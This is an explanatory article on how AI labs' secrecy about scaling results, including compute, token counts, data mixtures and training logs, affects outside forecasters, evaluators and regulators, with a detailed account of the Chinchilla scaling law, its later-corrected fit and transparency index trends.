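# Secrecy about AI scaling results and its effects on outside forecasting and oversight

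## Scaling results and who outside the labs uses them

A scaling result is a measurement of how an AI model's performance depends on the computing power, data and method used to train it. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these measurements to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. The leading labs published many of them until about 2022 and then largely stopped. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released some again. By then, many people outside the labs relied on such figures in their work, including forecasters who estimate how fast AI will advance, evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, and officials who write rules for the most powerful systems.

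### The formula

A language model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Its training text comes as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token better. Two quantities therefore describe the size of a run: N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple approximation connects the three:

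C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes roughly two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) checked the shortcut against a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10%. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities (parameters, tokens and compute) can work out the third, so a lab that publishes a model's size and token count also discloses its compute.

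A scaling law goes a step further and predicts how good the model will be. It is a formula fitted to many training runs, usually small ones, which the developer then extends to a run that nobody has yet paid for. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that a model's prediction error falls as a power law in size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann's team, at Google's laboratory DeepMind, wrote the relation in this form:

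L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. For example, many names can follow "she was called". A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having seen only D tokens. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

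Hoffmann and colleagues estimated all five constants by training over 400 models and picking the values that best matched the observed losses: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (Outsiders later found an error in this fit, but the published values are good enough to show how the formula works.) With these exponents, ten times as many parameters divides the size penalty by about 2.2, and ten times as much data divides the data penalty by about 1.9. Loss therefore keeps falling as developers spend more, but each further reduction of the same size costs much more than the last.

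The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model trained with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and far more text. The formula gives the following results for the two models.

| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
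| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty (A/N^α) | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Data penalty (B/D^β) | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Gopher's extra parameters lower its predicted loss by 0.03, but its shortage of text raises it by 0.09. A training run is compute-optimal when it splits a fixed compute budget between model size and data in the way that gives the lowest predicted loss. In the formula, this happens where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. At that point, shifting a little of the budget between size and data lowers one term of the loss by as much as it raises the other.

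The usual rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the rule minimises only training loss for a given training budget. A company that expects to serve a model to millions of users must also pay to run it. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so the company may save money by training a small model on far more tokens than the rule suggests. Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts at more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. That training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who knew only the model's size and assumed compute-optimal training would have guessed less than a tenth of that.

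### Loss, perplexity and reinforcement learning

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the calculation takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss is the average of these values over every token in held-out text, meaning text kept out of training. It is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, as if the model were choosing on average among seven equally likely tokens. Gopher's 1.99 corresponds to about 7.3.

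That gap mattered, though it was small. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a reason to care about such small differences. A good predictor of text is equivalent to a good compressor of it, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of what modern AI systems can do comes from training that compressor.

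However, loss figures can be compared only when they are measured under the same conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that a different tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) or different training data will change the score. OpenAI measured its own models on a fixed sample of its own code, so those numbers can't usefully be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94. Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur in text. They expect real tricks to be subtler, and conclude that unless one trusts the companies, competent auditors would have to read the datasets and the training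 code.

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first, general stage in which the model learns to predict text. A later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), has the model attempt tasks and rewards good outputs, such as a mathematical answer that a program can check. Pretraining loss does not measure what this stage adds. Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), noting that RL is where models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

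The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the growth of the industry's best score to April 2024, around the time reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived. Even a perfectly accurate pretraining scaling law would not have predicted this acceleration.

### What the data mixture and the training log add

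An outsider can learn from a final benchmark score how well a model did on one test, but not why it did that well or whether the next model will do better for the same reason. Two internal records help answer those questions.

One is the data mixture, meaning the sources of training text and their proportions. Chinchilla's was public: 45% from a large web collection, 30% books, 10% from a second web collection, 10% news, 4% computer code and 1% Wikipedia, which was used more than three times over in training. A reader of that list can ask whether a strong test result reflects ability or repetition. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves worried that more test material might have leaked into Chinchilla's training data than into Gopher's, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text. They put less weight on the tests where leakage was most likely.

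The data mixture also seems to account for a large part of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations at small scale. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the results are similar inside the labs, a company that discloses its model's architecture but not its data is withholding the more valuable part.

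The other record is the training log, which tracks loss during a run along with failures, restarts and changed settings. Chinchilla's developers, for instance, switched to a newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Their curves show that models trained with it finished clearly ahead of those trained with the old one but overtook them only about 80% of the way through, so a comparison at the halfway point would have favoured the old optimiser.

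Logs would also help answer larger questions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found from OpenAI's published figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This could mean that research itself has sped up. A pseudonymous forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, prefers the explanation that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and gained two years of ordinary improvements at once. Dated records of any failed runs would help greatly in deciding between the two explanations, because the published chart gives only one point per model and is consistent with both.

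### What forecasters, evaluators and regulators need

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests six methods that forecasters could use to predict what future models will be able to do. Some predict a benchmark score directly from an input such as training compute or release date. Others first predict an intermediate measure of general ability, then use it to predict the score. Training compute is often not public, which pushes outsiders towards release date, a cruder input that is always available.

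Compute alone would not be enough in any case. In 2021 a group of 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would be 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed that mark in March 2022 with no more compute than Gopher had used. The gain came from dividing the same compute budget differently, so a forecaster who tracked only compute would have had no warning. Forecasters therefore also need to measure algorithmic progress, but small public experiments may mislead them because some improvements grow with scale, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an example with invented numbers, a technique that gives a 1.1-times gain at 10²⁰ FLOP gives a 4-times gain at 10²⁵. Patel and Han worked at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so their figure of 3.7 may understate how much better designs help a large lab. Davidson asks AI companies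 to publish the measurements that would settle such questions, since only they train at the relevant scale.

Finally, forecasters lack a way to infer a model's abilities from its loss, and disclosure may help less with this than one would hope. A scaling law can predict next year's loss to two decimal places without indicating whether a model at that loss can run a cyberattack. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment reprinted by Mowshowitz, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on its vertical axis. The labs have more data for studying the link between loss and abilities, but it is not clear that they have found it.

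Evaluators test one model at one moment, and their conclusion is useful only as long as later models resemble it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, intended its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 to cover near-future models too. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" with raising the evaluators' confidence that their measurements were not misleading. Tests of the finished model alone could not have provided that assurance. Evaluators also need to know how fast models are improving, because if loss falls seven times faster than before, a safety margin equal to one year of progress at the old rate lasts less than two months.

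Regulators must first establish which models a rule covers. Many rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has extra duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and laws in California and New York also use thresholds. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and because scaling laws connect it loosely to ability. But the calculation requires the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. If a developer keeps the token count secret, a model with 140 billion parameters could fall on either side of the European threshold. At 20 tokens per parameter, its compute would be about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold. With the 15 trillion tokens reported for Llama 3, it would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the extra duties would apply.

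Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws of this kind largely assume models become more capable through more pretraining, but companies have since found other ways to improve them, including RL and longer reasoning at the time of use. A rule that counted only pretraining would treat GPT-4o and o3 as much alike. A regulator therefore needs to know how much of a model's ability came from later stages, which can't be determined from N or D.

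### Four routes to the information

Outsiders learn about scaling in four ways. One is public disclosure, the release of information that anyone can read and check. It serves forecasters best, but it puts the company at a disadvantage. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer view of where it stands. Some disclosures also don't serve every user. OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka soon asked for the same plot against training compute, which a regulator with a compute threshold would want.

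Confidential reporting goes only to a government body or an appointed evaluator that must keep the material secret. In 2026 METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff saw performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The public received much less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold material "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such an arrangement can give an overseer nearly everything it needs but add little to what independent forecasters know.

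Outsiders can seldom check a leak, and they get only the fragment the source happened to have. In early 2025, press reports of disappointing training runs were part of the case that pretraining might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's own chart later supported those reports, showing that its loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Loss then fell steeply, so the reports were a reasonably accurate account of those runs but a poor guide to what pretraining could still achieve.

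Outsiders infer some of what the labs keep secret from public evidence. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page draws on a database of more than 3,700 models and on estimates from chip sales and data centres. Epoch's researchers also time the responses of public models. They found that the wait for GPT-5.6's first word grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the wait for Anthropic's Claude 5 models grows almost in proportion to it, a clue to how each company designed its system. This method works only on models that a company has put on sale. For a model still in training, outsiders have little evidence besides the chips and electricity it uses.

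## The Chinchilla scaling law and the error outsiders found in it

Hoffmann and colleagues published constants for the Chinchilla law that came from a faulty fit. Outsiders discovered the error two years later by working from a figure in the paper. The law had corrected one that OpenAI published in 2020, and outsiders eventually also explained why the two laws disagreed.

### The 2020 law and its replacement

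At OpenAI, Kaplan and colleagues had found that, for training compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By this result, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about five times larger but train it on less than twice as much text. Developers built very large models and trained them on little text. Megatron-Turing NLG, for example, had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

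DeepMind's team estimated the best split in three ways. It trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which reached the lowest loss at each level of compute. It also fixed nine compute budgets, tried a range of model sizes at each, and found the best size by fitting a parabola to the losses. Finally, it calculated the best split from the fitted formula for L. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so size and data should grow at about the same rate. By the first method, a model of 520 billion parameters needs 11 trillion tokens, about 40 times what Megatron-Turing NLG received.

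Hoffmann's team suspected that the two labs disagreed because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They approximated the 2020 set-up from its published settings, trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and corrected one thing at a time.

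| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Keep the learning rate constant within a run, but tune it and the batch size for each model size | 0.50 |

DeepMind's explanation moves the exponent by only 0.03, and the last row reaches 0.50 without it. Most of the gap came from bookkeeping and settings. Kaplan's team had left the last layer out of its compute count, which misses up to about 90% of the computation in the smallest models. It had also given every model the same warm-up, an opening period in which the learning rate rises from zero. The warm-up was so long that small models reached their best stopping point before it ended. (Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88. The published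 0.73 includes a later adjustment for batch size.)

Porian and colleagues could do this without data from either lab's runs because Kaplan's paper gave the batch size, the warm-up length and the schedule. This description of the method was enough, at least for an effect that shows up in models small enough for academics to train.

### Data recovered from a figure

The third method's exponent of 0.46 looked close to those of the other two, and Hoffmann's team attributed the difference to a slight curve in the data. But the constants fitted by the third method imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, and the team had trained Chinchilla on 20 per parameter. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI set out to redo the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

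The Epoch team did not have the losses as a dataset, so it extracted them from a figure DeepMind had made. Each dot in the figure represented a run, with its position showing model size and compute and its colour showing loss. The figure was a vector graphic, a file that stores the position and colour of every dot, so the team could read the values with a script. It recovered 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01, and set aside five outliers before fitting.

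| Constant | Original, unrounded | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (125) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1,293) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The changes in E and β are statistically significant. B changes most, but the data determine it too poorly for its change to be significant. The refit matched 90% of the recovered runs better than the constants printed in the paper did.

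Part of the error came from rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found a more precise value, 0.2849, in comments in its public source file. Rounding β down raises the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens.

Even the unrounded constants fitted badly, because the fitting program had stopped too early. The program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when further steps bring too little improvement. DeepMind's team had set it to minimise the average error over all runs instead of the sum, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller.

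The early stop also explains the paper's implausibly narrow confidence intervals. To estimate its uncertainty, the team had refitted the formula to 100 random subsamples of the data. Each refit barely moved from its starting point, so the estimates were nearly identical. The published interval for the model-size exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

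Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the DeepMind paper, publicly confirmed the cause within weeks of the Epoch team's first version. By then the error had stood for two years. It probably did little harm to Chinchilla, whose size agrees with the first two methods, but it misled people who used the formula itself, many of them outsiders. Besiroglu and colleagues list work that used the formula to study the carbon footprint of training, weigh training costs against running costs, and predict benchmark scores. Epoch's own researchers had used its constants to put an upper bound on the compute needed for a model that could replace human researchers.

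### The correction at 10²⁶ FLOP

The size of the error depends on how far one extrapolates. Minimising the predicted loss for a fixed budget, with C = 6ND, gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = C/(6N), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The table applies this to a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times Chinchilla's.

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
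| Original, as printed | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 153 | 1.80 |
| Original, unrounded | 424 billion | 39 trillion | 93 | 1.79 |
| Refit | 1.02 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 16 | 1.88 |

The refit calls for a model three times larger than the printed constants do, trained on a third of the text. If the refit is right, a developer who followed the printed constants would end up with a loss only 0.005 above the best possible, but could have reached that loss with about 35% less compute. The refit also matters to forecasters, because the printed constants predict a loss at 10²⁶ FLOP slightly below 1.82, the refit's estimate of the limit that no model can get below. That estimate is uncertain by about 0.03, so the two predictions do not strictly contradict each other, but the refit leaves much less room for improvement through scale alone.

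The first method in Hoffmann's paper had already projected 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 21 trillion tokens for a model of 1 trillion parameters, close to the refit. A forecaster who used those projections would have been far more accurate than one who put the printed constants into the formula.

The constants also affect forecasts of when developers will run out of text. If the usable stock is 50 trillion tokens, a compute-optimal run would need all of it at 10²⁶ FLOP under the printed constants, but not until about 10²⁷ FLOP under the refit. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, the correction would delay the shortage by about 20 months. A popular blog post, "chinchilla's wild implications", had used the faulty constants to illustrate the idea that developers might be running out of data.

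Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, project that training sets will match the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train on more than the compute-optimal amount. Developers already do this. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was reportedly trained on about three and a half times as much text as is optimal for its compute under the refit, so overtraining can cancel the whole delay. DeepMind's runs also used less than one full pass through their data, so they can't show how much a developer short of text would gain by repeating it.

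The refit is uncertain at this scale. Besiroglu and colleagues found it consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP or more, which means 8 to 26 trillion tokens at exactly 10²⁶ FLOP. The printed constants give 50 trillion, well outside that range, but even with the refit, a forecaster estimating when the text shortage will begin faces a threefold uncertainty in the demand for text alone.

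### What open training records add

From a plot of final losses, the Epoch team could not tell why the five runs it set aside had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar compute. Including them raises β from 0.37 to 0.45. The models in those runs were trained on very little text for their size, so the formula may not hold for such models, but something may also have gone wrong during training. A training log would help distinguish between these explanations.

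The sizes of the models are also in doubt. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the parameter counts from the layer dimensions in DeepMind's paper. Their counts differed from the paper's for all 50 models it lists, by as much as 15.2%. When they reran the fit with Epoch's public code, the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they used, which is reassuring for anyone who relies only on that rule. DeepMind's model code would have shown which counts were correct.

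A few developers have published much more. In 2022, Meta released the logbook of OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model. The log describes hardware failures, dozens of restarts and mid-run changes to the learning rate. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia in 2023, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order, with copies saved throughout training. The Allen Institute for AI has released the data, code and logs of its OLMo models since 2024, including Olmo 3 in late 2025. In 2026, the open project Marin released Delphi, a set of training runs designed for fitting scaling laws.

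OPT's logbook covers one large run, which isn't enough to fit a scaling law, but it shows how many interventions may lie behind one point on a chart. Saved copies of a model and records of its loss during training let an analyst see when it reached a given loss, as well as where it finished. Porian and colleagues needed this kind of record to find the warm-up problem. They measured each model at a series of compute levels and found that small models reached their best point while the learning rate was still rising. They published their data, code and saved models.

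Most scaling papers disclose less. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers and found that 19 supplied analysis code and 17 supplied scores or saved models. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, the step where DeepMind's team made its error.

### Old runs in current forecasts

Outsiders have since applied Epoch's technique to Meta's Llama 3 paper. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) extracted the small-scale runs from one of its figures. Their reconstruction gave the same data exponent that Meta had reported, 0.537, which suggests that they recovered the points accurately. Meta had used the parabola method, but the true curve is only approximately a parabola, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola can be in the wrong place, especially when the tested sizes are not centred on the best one. Compared with a direct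 fit of the formula, Meta's method overstated the best number of tokens by about 60% at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model. Czech and colleagues estimated the waste at 6.5% of the training budget, or $1.4 million. When they removed the badly centred runs, the two methods nearly agreed.

The 2022 results are also still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, teaches the Chinchilla law. It attributes the disagreement with Kaplan's 2020 results to their reliance on the early stages of training, which is close to the explanation that Porian's experiments had ruled out two years earlier. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula and tests it partly on the Chinchilla runs.

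Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how weakly such data constrain extrapolation. They used four public sets of runs: Epoch's reconstruction of the Chinchilla runs, the Llama 3 runs, Delphi and a set from Apple. Both researchers worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, where the Chinchilla runs came from, yet the paper cites Epoch's reconstruction for them. For each set they ran the standard fitting procedure, searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The curves' predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Better software for fitting the curves would remove some of this spread, but in a synthetic example two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

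Forecasts for current models extrapolate by much more than a factor of 300. The largest budget in DeepMind's parabola experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP extends them by a factor of more than 30,000. Chinchilla and Gopher are the only large runs in the paper that can be used to check such a forecast, and both used less than a hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP. A lab that has trained models at 10²⁵ FLOP can test its formula against them before it commits to a larger run.

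## The GPT-4 report and the retreat from publication

OpenAI described such a test in March 2023, when it released GPT-4, but left out the numbers others would need to check it. Its paper on GPT-3, three years earlier, had given the model's size (175 billion parameters), the number of training tokens (300 billion), the compute and the data mixture. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits all of these, as well as the hardware and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not say which reason applied to which detail. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

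### What the GPT-4 chart shows

OpenAI did publish one scaling result. Its team trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code, which the team had kept out of the training data. C is training compute, and c is the irreducible loss, like E in the Chinchilla formula. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows. The team made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was close to the predicted value.

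The chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 sits at 1 and a model with a thousandth of its compute sits at 0.001. If x is that fraction and C₄ is GPT-4's compute, the formula becomes

L = (aC₄^b)x^b + c

Anyone who read the points off the chart, as Epoch's team later did with DeepMind's figure, could estimate b, c and the product in brackets, but could not separate a from C₄. They could therefore estimate how far the loss would fall with ten times GPT-4's compute, but not how many FLOP that was, what it would cost or when a company could afford it. With a good value for C₄, from a leak or an outside estimate, they could plot the whole curve against compute in FLOP.

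Even then, the curve would not show how OpenAI had divided its compute between model size and data, because compute is the formula's only input. Other developers could not place their own models on the chart because they did not have the code sample. OpenAI did not publish the constants or a margin of error, so a reader can't tell how much of the close match was luck.

Within the month, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used the chart, Kaplan's 2020 scaling laws and a guess at GPT-4's size to estimate that the model was trained on about 28 trillion tokens. That was about 60 times what OpenAI had available for GPT-3 and 20 times the largest training set that any developer had reported. The guessed size, the old scaling laws or both could have been wrong, and readers could not tell which from OpenAI's report.

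OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Abilities like this are harder to predict than loss. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

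OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped others would do the same. A public register might have been more useful to forecasters than GPT-4's parameter count, because it would have given them evidence they lack on the link between training inputs and abilities, without describing the training method. But readers saw the HumanEval predictions only after OpenAI had the results, and had to trust the company about when it had made them.

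### Google's reports and DeepMind's publication rules

Google's report on PaLM 2, published in May 2023, withheld the models' exact sizes. It disclosed only that the largest model was significantly smaller than the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM but used more training compute. Since C ≈ 6ND, the new model must have been trained on more than PaLM's 780 billion tokens, but outsiders could not work out how many more. The report did include new scaling experiments, at budgets of 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, which confirmed DeepMind's finding, already known to Google's competitors, that size and data should grow at about the same rate.

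Google's *Gemini* (December 2023) gives sizes only for the two smallest models in the family, which have 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters and run on phones and similar devices. For Gemini Ultra, the largest, it gives the type of chip used to train it but not the number, mentioning only "a large fleet" spread over several data centres.

Google said it chose the token count for its largest models by following Hoffmann's approach. If that meant 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and C ≈ 120N², where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in FLOP. A reader who knew any one of these could then calculate the other two. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP would imply about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. Google published none of the three. The ratio is also uncertain, because a lab that repeats Hoffmann's experiments on its own data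 may find a different one.

| | Chinchilla (2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | PaLM 2 (May 2023) | Gemini Ultra (December 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | Withheld | Fewer than PaLM | Withheld |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld, method named |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Withheld | More than PaLM | Withheld |
| Data mixture | Percentages by source | Withheld | Types of source | Types of source |
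| Scaling results | Over 400 runs, fitted formula | Curves with relative compute | Small-scale runs | None |

Google was more open about engineering. It reported that the share of time its largest training job spent on useful new steps had risen from 85% to 97%, and that it expected hidden hardware errors to disrupt training every week or two. Training logs record this sort of detail, but it is of little use to a forecaster without the loss values.

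The missing data mixture also makes the published test scores harder to interpret. Google found that a hundred extra training steps on web extracts related to HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, raised Gemini Ultra's score on it to 96.0%. Google took this as a sign that such scores are sensitive to the contents of the pretraining data, and reported HellaSwag only under conditions meant to limit the problem. Readers would need the mixture to apply the same caution to Ultra's other scores.

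In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, drawing on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces a passage in which one researcher says they cannot imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers now. Google's 2017 transformer paper introduced the architecture behind nearly all large language models, including GPT-4.

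Some papers never came out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, another account of the same reporting, says these included comparisons that made Gemini look bad. If so, the rules protected the company's reputation as well as its methods, and neither of the reasons OpenAI gave in 2023 would justify protecting a reputation. The evidence is anonymous testimony to one newspaper, though seven sources is a fair number for a claim about internal rules.

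### Measuring the retreat

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project led by researchers at Stanford, tries to measure how much AI companies disclose. It scores each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each indicator satisfied. The 2025 edition has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on its use. Two researchers score each indicator independently and settle any disagreement by discussion. Companies can then contest the result or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points in 2025.

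*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for both Elon Musk's company xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

Training data and compute were among the most opaque topics. Companies satisfied on average 15% of the indicators on data properties, such as size and composition, and 26% of those on compute. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on both. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. Wan and colleagues also found that developers said the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. Those models matter most to forecasters and to regulators who use compute thresholds.

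The fall of 17 points exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the Index scored a different set of companies in 2025. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) covered 14 developers. The 2025 edition omitted five of them and added four others. The individual scores make it possible to separate the effect of this turnover from changes in companies' behaviour.

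| Step | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| Remove the five that left | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| Give the other nine their 2025 scores | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Add the four newcomers | 40.7 | −8.5 |

Only about a third of the fall came from the nine companies that the Index scored in both years. Half came from four newcomers, which averaged 21.5: xAI, Midjourney and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The average for the nine understates how far most of them fell, because IBM and Writer improved so much. The other seven fell by an average of almost 15 points.

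Part of that decline reflects a harder test. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine were unchanged, and the team deliberately made several stricter. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of approached companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. When a company refuses, the researchers have to search for public information, which is easy to miss and may not exist. They scored Mistral, which fell by 37 points, and Anthropic, which fell by 5, in this way. Co-operation also raised the 2024 scores, because developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each for that edition.

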